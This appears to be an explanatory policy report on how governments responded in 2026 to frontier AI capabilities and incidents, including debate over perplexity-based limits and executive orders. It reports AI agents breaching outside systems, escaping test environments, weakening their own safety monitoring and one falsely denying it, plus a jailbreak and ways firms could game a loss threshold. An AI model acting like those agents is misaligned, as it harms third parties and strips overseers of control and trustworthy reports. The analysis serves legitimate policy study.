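On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of his company's models and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first of two main training stages, in which the model learns to predict text. It does not measure what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for success.

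*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's general measure of ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In principle, it could do this by changing how the software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a certain word a probability of 0.25. If the word is a single token, the loss is 1.39. If the software splits it into two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the average loss per token is 0.69. The model predicts the word equally well in both cases, so a company facing a limit could use longer tokens to report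 a higher loss. Dividing by the number of characters instead would prevent this, but other methods would still work. For example, OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase. Under a limit based on that measure, a company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it in the second stage.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous, because it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. He considers that stage of training more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for it and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

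Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers one estimate of how much a limit might still achieve. Among models with public weights and the same perplexity, ability still rose at 52% of the speed of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over, particularly since companies under a limit would put much more effort into everything it did not cover.

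Slowing progress by half could still be valuable if it gave researchers time to improve monitoring. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A model trained with a new, more efficient method would stay under a compute threshold, but its perplexity would show the improvement.

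Each trigger discussed so far has a similar gap. A compute threshold misses gains from better methods, a perplexity threshold misses gains from reinforcement learning, and a test of one dangerous ability misses the others. A rule that depends on one number also gives companies a reason to make progress in ways that don't change that number. Kaplan would therefore track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. If crossing any of the four thresholds triggered safeguards, a company would have to stay short of all four to avoid them, which would be hard to do without making a weaker model.

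Adding measures brings back the old disputes. An auditor with the model and an agreed text could check its loss in an afternoon, but deciding whether a model can evade monitoring means judging an ability, which raises the same problems of wording, test conditions and margins that Anthropic met with biological weapons. Pachocki's proposal also leaves each company to adopt the limits for itself, so a company could revise the limits when its next model approached them.

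## How political conditions and real incidents shaped the response

A capability threshold is useful only if somebody is willing and able to act when a model crosses it. Political scientists have spent decades studying why governments act on some problems and leave others alone. Three of their theories predict different responses to an AI test result.

### Three theories of policy change

Political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when three streams meet. In the problem stream, events and statistics persuade people that something needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals until they seem feasible and acceptable. The political stream consists of public opinion, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. When the three meet, a policy window opens for a short time, and policy entrepreneurs, people who already have a proposal, try to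 get it adopted. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies this theory to American AI policy.

On this theory, a test result can supply only the problem. It is likely to lead to a law only if somebody already has a proposal ready and the politics are favourable, and the law is likely to resemble that proposal more than a response to the result. The EU fits this well, since ChatGPT led officials to change a law they were already writing.

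Thomas Birkland studied how oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents affect policy. He called these focusing events, which he defined as sudden, uncommon events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm later. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public learns of the event at the same time as officials. An AI model passing an exam meets almost none of these conditions. A demonstration of dangerous capability might qualify because it reveals possible harm, and an AI agent breaking into a government database is a better candidate.

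Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed in 1993 that policy usually stays stable for long periods because a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups controls each issue and shares a view of it. Change comes suddenly, when outsiders persuade people to see the issue differently or move it to another institution. Government budgets follow this pattern. If yearly changes in spending followed a bell curve, only about one in 370 would be more than three standard deviations from the average. Baumgartner, Jones and other researchers found many more changes of that size, and many more years with almost no change. Under their theory, most AI results would have no effect on policy and a few would have a disproportionate one.

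All three theories are easier to apply after the event. Observers usually decide a policy window was open once they know a law has passed, so Kingdon's theory in particular can fit almost any outcome. It is most useful for predicting what a new policy will contain.

### What American officials noticed before ChatGPT

Schiff examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government listed as central to its AI strategy. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by hand, recording the problems, solutions and events each one mentioned. His definition of a focusing event was broader than Birkland's and included technical advances and wins at games.

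Nearly 96% of the events in the documents were what Schiff calls traditional, such as technical advances, games, military competition and industry adoption of AI. The rest were protests, scandals and disasters, which only ten documents mentioned. Many such events occurred during the period, including wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes.

American officials noticed capability results before 2021, but they treated them as a reason to speed up AI development. Most of the solutions in the documents were traditional, such as more research funding, better access to data and more training for skilled workers.

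The finding fits poorly with Birkland's theory, because the documents reflected the harmful events less than the harmless ones. Schiff cautions that the documents come mainly from executive agencies and that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public instead. He also labelled all the events himself, so nobody has checked whether a second reader would label them the same way.

Kingdon's policy stream, the supply of available policy proposals, may explain part of the pattern. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as innovation, but often without a specific proposal. Schiff suggests that privacy did better than inequality because officials could imagine a technical fix for it.

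Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* that ChatGPT's launch was a focusing event that strengthened the largest technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three, and argue that the companies that own the digital infrastructure dominate it and also influence the other streams, mainly to serve their own interests. This seems plausible for frontier AI, because officials who want to know what a new model can do usually have to ask the company that built it. But this influence does not amount to control, since the EU's new duties of 2023 applied to many of the same companies.

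### Rivalry, lobbying, parties and voters

People who want stricter rules on AI usually blame competition with China, industry lobbying, party division and a lack of public pressure. An episode in May 2026 illustrates the first two. The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch President Trump sign an order on AI security, then abruptly cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had campaigned against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

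He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a new model before the developer shared it with other partners, and the final order allowed 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14. The companies' pressure therefore seems to have cut the review period by two-thirds without stopping the policy. The May draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing, so the pressure was not what made the policy voluntary.

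Companies have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state laws on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The act still became law a few weeks later, in a weaker form. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

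Party division explains less of the response. President Biden's order was revoked after the White House changed parties, but a Democratic governor vetoed California's strictest bill. In July 2025, a Republican-led Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. In May 2026, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models. Tech Policy Press saw a bipartisan consensus forming on that point. The parties agree on some AI policies, but giving intelligence agencies early access is a much smaller step than limiting the release of models.

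Polls suggest that most Americans would support stricter AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But when Gallup has asked people to name the country's most important problem, very few have mentioned technology of any kind.

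Wide support for a bill can have little effect if few supporters would change their vote over it. Suppose 80% of a district's 100,000 voters favour a safety bill, but only 1% of those supporters would switch because of it. A legislator who opposed the bill would lose 800 votes, while an advertising campaign that turned 1% of all voters against the legislator, on any subject, would lose them 1,000. If 2% of supporters would switch, opposing the bill would lose the legislator 1,600 votes, more than the campaign would. Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, so polls from early in the year may understate the pressure on politicians by the end of it.

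### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

The strongest evidence that a capability changed American policy comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. Until then, the Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI companies, though the government already tested models with the companies' agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May.

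On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering an order on how to evaluate advanced models. He said models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only once "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", and added that "Mythos is the first". According to MeriTalk, he said the order would probably apply first to Mythos, and that he and his colleagues were working on the issue "almost full time".

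A senior official had therefore named the model while the government was still writing the policy. The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers only to "advanced AI capabilities" that bring new national security considerations and doesn't mention Mythos, but it closely matches what Mythos could do. It gives agencies 30 days to strengthen their cyber defences, creates a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and calls for a classified test of models' cyber skills. It has no provisions specific to biological weapons, although companies had been reporting warning signs about those for a year.

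News reports also link Mythos to the executive order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) says Mythos partly inspired the earlier draft, and *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) says concerns about the model triggered the order.

The order also contains a government capability threshold, which is rare. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access and help select the trusted partners who see the model next, but it doesn't have to do either. Hassett had compared the plan to drug approval, which a company legally needs before it can sell a drug, but an AI company can skip this review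 and release its model as planned. The order scores 2 on the response scale.

Outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies. The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August without disclosing its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

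Baumgartner and Jones's theory fits the order well. An issue that the White House had treated mainly as a matter of innovation moved to the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, and policy changed within two months. Those institutions have their own interests, however. An intelligence agency, for example, may fear a model that can break into computers but want to use it just as much. An essay in Tech Policy Press also objects that a model the NSA has examined in secret has not passed a safety review.

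### The June ban on foreign access

Ten days after signing the order, the administration went much further. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could not comply without shutting out everyone, so it disabled both models worldwide. They stayed offline for more than two weeks.

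This was a binding limit on release, which gets a 4. It also departed from the administration's earlier course. A year earlier, Commerce had said it would scrap a Biden-era rule on AI exports, arguing that it would have stifled innovation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the new directive unprecedented. The legal basis was probably a 2018 law that lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used this power for shipments of chip-making equipment to China.

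The government did not publish its reasons. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep users from reaching Mythos's cyber skills. If the jailbreak was the true reason, a dangerous capability led directly to the strictest kind of response, before anyone had reported harm from it.

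The other explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic also said the same jailbreak would elicit similar capabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not restrict. A government worried only about the capability should have restricted both companies' models.

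That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had a strong interest in making it and Mythos Preview may have been better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Anthropic had also spent months describing Mythos as dangerous. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, said that a company that calls its product a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it.

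The capability was probably necessary for the ban, since the Commerce Department would have had trouble justifying a national security order against a harmless chatbot. The feud may explain why the ban was so broad and applied only to Anthropic. The ban is the clearest case of a capability result preceding a binding limit, and it counts against the claim that such results don't lead to large policy shifts. It is a poor model for future policy, because one department imposed it on one company by private letter and lifted it within weeks.

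Rivalry with other countries did not prevent this restriction and may have encouraged it. The argument that rules would help China is weaker when the rule stops foreigners from using an American model. Critics pointed out that the administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China at the same time, so its strategy seemed inconsistent.

### AI agents that broke into other systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the Australian government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

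Other companies disclosed similar cases. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also reported an incident. In September Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

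OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026).

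The Medicare breach meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was unusual, it affected a particular institution, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the direct harm was small, and the three-month delay made the breach much less sudden. The delay also shows that a government without a good way to detect such intrusions can depend on the company responsible to report them.

Australia's response gets a 1 so far because the tighter rules it was planning by November were not yet in force. The government has known about the breach for only about three months, and even a rushed law usually takes longer.

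The European Commission could move faster because it already had the powers it needed. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

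These investigations would be serious for the companies, but they would enforce a law the EU adopted in 2024. The response scale grades new policy, so this also gets a 1. It is a good example of Kingdon's theory, because the incident mattered most where officials had already prepared a response. The Commission may still find that the law does not apply. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, the incidents will have revealed a gap in the law, and closing it would require a new policy.

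### Warnings from insiders

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he thought current models posed little danger.

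Others followed, including David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who cared about safety to leave the leading AI companies.

Officials can learn from an insider's warning how people with access to unpublished evidence interpret that evidence. Unlike a test result or an incident, however, the warning gives them little new evidence about what a model can do. Resigning makes the warning more credible because it requires a sacrifice. Coxon gave up a job at a company worth close to a trillion dollars, whereas an executive who warns about AI can keep both the job and the shares. Officials still cannot check the evidence behind the warning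 unless the employee is free to share it, which is one reason California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

No government has adopted a new duty that anyone can clearly trace to these warnings, so the response scores at most a 1. The warnings may have made voters care more, which would put pressure on politicians only later. They came in the same weeks as the disclosures about AI agents, so nobody can separate the public's reactions to the two.

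### "Super Intelligence" in official language

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as the preferred term in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The Commerce Department's testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

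The order changed what officials call the technology but put no new duty on anyone who builds it. Outside the government, superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. A reader who found the term in a federal document might think officials had concluded that such a system existed, even though the term could refer to simple software such as a spam filter. The change also makes it harder to use official language as evidence of concern, since agencies' mentions of superintelligence would jump at the end of September because of the new terminology alone.

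The accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed the same day had more content. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia agreed to set up four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The companies also agreed to ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording to the incidents the companies had just disclosed.

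Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. The accord gets a 2 because the government obtained voluntary commitments but created no requirements. A company that ignored all four layers would face embarrassment but no legal penalty, unless it had made separate promises under a state law such as SB 53.

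The accord could matter more later. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Kingdon would recognise this as preparation in the policy stream. If a serious incident followed, legislators would have a list of measures that six companies had already accepted. Because the companies helped to choose those measures, the list could also limit what legislators consider, which is the kind of influence that Khanal and colleagues describe.

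The government's ability to check the companies' work is also uncertain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator that answers to politicians may find it harder to publish results that hurt companies they favour or help companies they dislike.

### Britain and China

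On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact, which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

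The proposal gets a 1, or a low 2 for the committee. It also postpones a decision at home. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter (December 2026) reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. An international agreement would reduce the fear that strict countries will fall behind, but it would also give every major government a chance to delay.

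China's government has also moved towards new rules. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

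China's plan to legislate weakens the argument that American rules would let an unregulated rival take the lead, though the plan may not become law. China already requires approval before companies release chatbots to the public, so it may extend its existing system rather than adopt a new approach.

China's clearest new step was its October proposal to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. This is a binding duty to disclose, so it rates a 3. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the controls would also keep valuable technology in China. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, so a dangerous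 model would remain available abroad if its developer offered it online.

### Whether harm would be enough

Many people who study AI risk expect governments to act once AI does serious damage. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, tested this idea against the history of treaties. It found five conditions that seemed to help an alarming event lead to an international agreement: an established institution that could bring countries together, clear evidence of what caused the harm, damage that crossed borders, governments with compatible interests, and a workable solution.

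The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 met all five conditions. Fallout spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it within two days, before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Within five months, countries adopted two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

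The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, seven years before Chernobyl, led to no treaty because it harmed nobody abroad and the United States could fix the problems it revealed without other countries' help. It did lead the American nuclear industry to create an institute whose members inspected one another's plants. After Chernobyl, that institute became the model for a worldwide association. Smaller events can therefore be useful even when governments do little at the time.

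The amount of harm an incident causes explains surprisingly little about the policy response. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but produced only a non-binding plan. Covid-19 killed millions of people, with deaths in almost every country, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Governments' disagreement about how the pandemic started also made cooperation harder.

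The Montreal Protocol, the most successful treaty in the study, followed a scientific discovery. Chemists warned in 1974 that some industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, but the chemical industry held off regulation for ten years. By 1985, a United Nations agency had done preparatory work for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and begun supporting regulation. That year, researchers found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, countries signed the protocol, which has eliminated 98% of the gases it covers.

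The ozone hole is relevant to AI because it was more like a test result than a disaster. It was a measurement of a growing danger, and governments acted on it before most of the damage had occurred. Harm was therefore not necessary for a policy response, just as it was not sufficient. But the measurement concerned a specific danger, and officials knew which products were causing it. An AI system's exam score does not measure a specific danger or show what would cause one, while a test of its hacking skills does at least measure a specific danger.

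The 2026 incidents met some of the five conditions. OpenAI's agent crossed a border, and the company's admission made the cause unusually clear. But AI had no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and American and Chinese interests were far apart. A larger attack by an unidentified agent might meet the conditions less well than the minor Medicare breach did, because each government could blame a different company or country.

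The study rests on four main cases, chosen partly because people who work on AI governance often cite them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so four cases cannot show which conditions are essential or whether one can make up for another. The Option Space describes the result as a rough map. The more reliable lesson, drawn from the details of each case, is that the institutions and solutions that mattered existed before the alarming event.

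### What caused the responses of 2026

The table grades the main responses up to 4 December 2026, with "link" in the same sense as before.

| Event | Government | Main response | Grade | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's cyber skills | United States | Order on voluntary model evaluation | 2 | Strong |
| Reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | United States | Ban on foreign access, lifted within weeks | 4 | Moderate, because of the feud with Anthropic |
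| Medicare breach | Australia | Condemnation and plans for tighter rules | 1 | Strong |
| Agent hacks | European Union | Questions and planned investigations under existing law | 1 | Strong |
| Agent hacks | United States | Company accord | 2 | Moderate |
| Insider warnings | All | No new duty clearly traceable to them | 0–1 | Weak |

Dangerous capabilities got higher grades than incidents, the opposite of what most discussions of warning shots would suggest. But the events differed in too many ways to conclude from the table that governments respond more to capabilities than to harm. Governments had eight months to respond to Mythos Preview and about three months to respond to the Medicare breach. The incidents were also minor, so they provide little evidence of how governments would respond to an AI system that killed people.

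The American responses are easier to compare because the same administration made all of them. It acted within two months on a model that could hack, but issued no comparable order in 2025 after the companies' warnings about biological weapons. One possible reason is that the evidence about hacking was stronger. Another is that hacking threatened banks and government networks immediately and also interested the intelligence agencies. Both explanations fit the timing. Better tests for biological risk should produce a similar order if the strength of the evidence mattered most, but might change very little if the interest of powerful agencies mattered more.

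Mythos made officials more alert to hacking before the agent incidents became public, and the incidents made Coxon's warning easier to believe. A government that acted in October could have been responding to any or all of these events.

Successive drafts of a policy are better evidence of what caused a change than the order of events is. Two versions of the June order, written about two weeks apart, differ mainly in the length of the review period, so the companies' campaign is the most likely reason for that change. A draft from before April would similarly show how much Mythos had added, but the administration has not published one.
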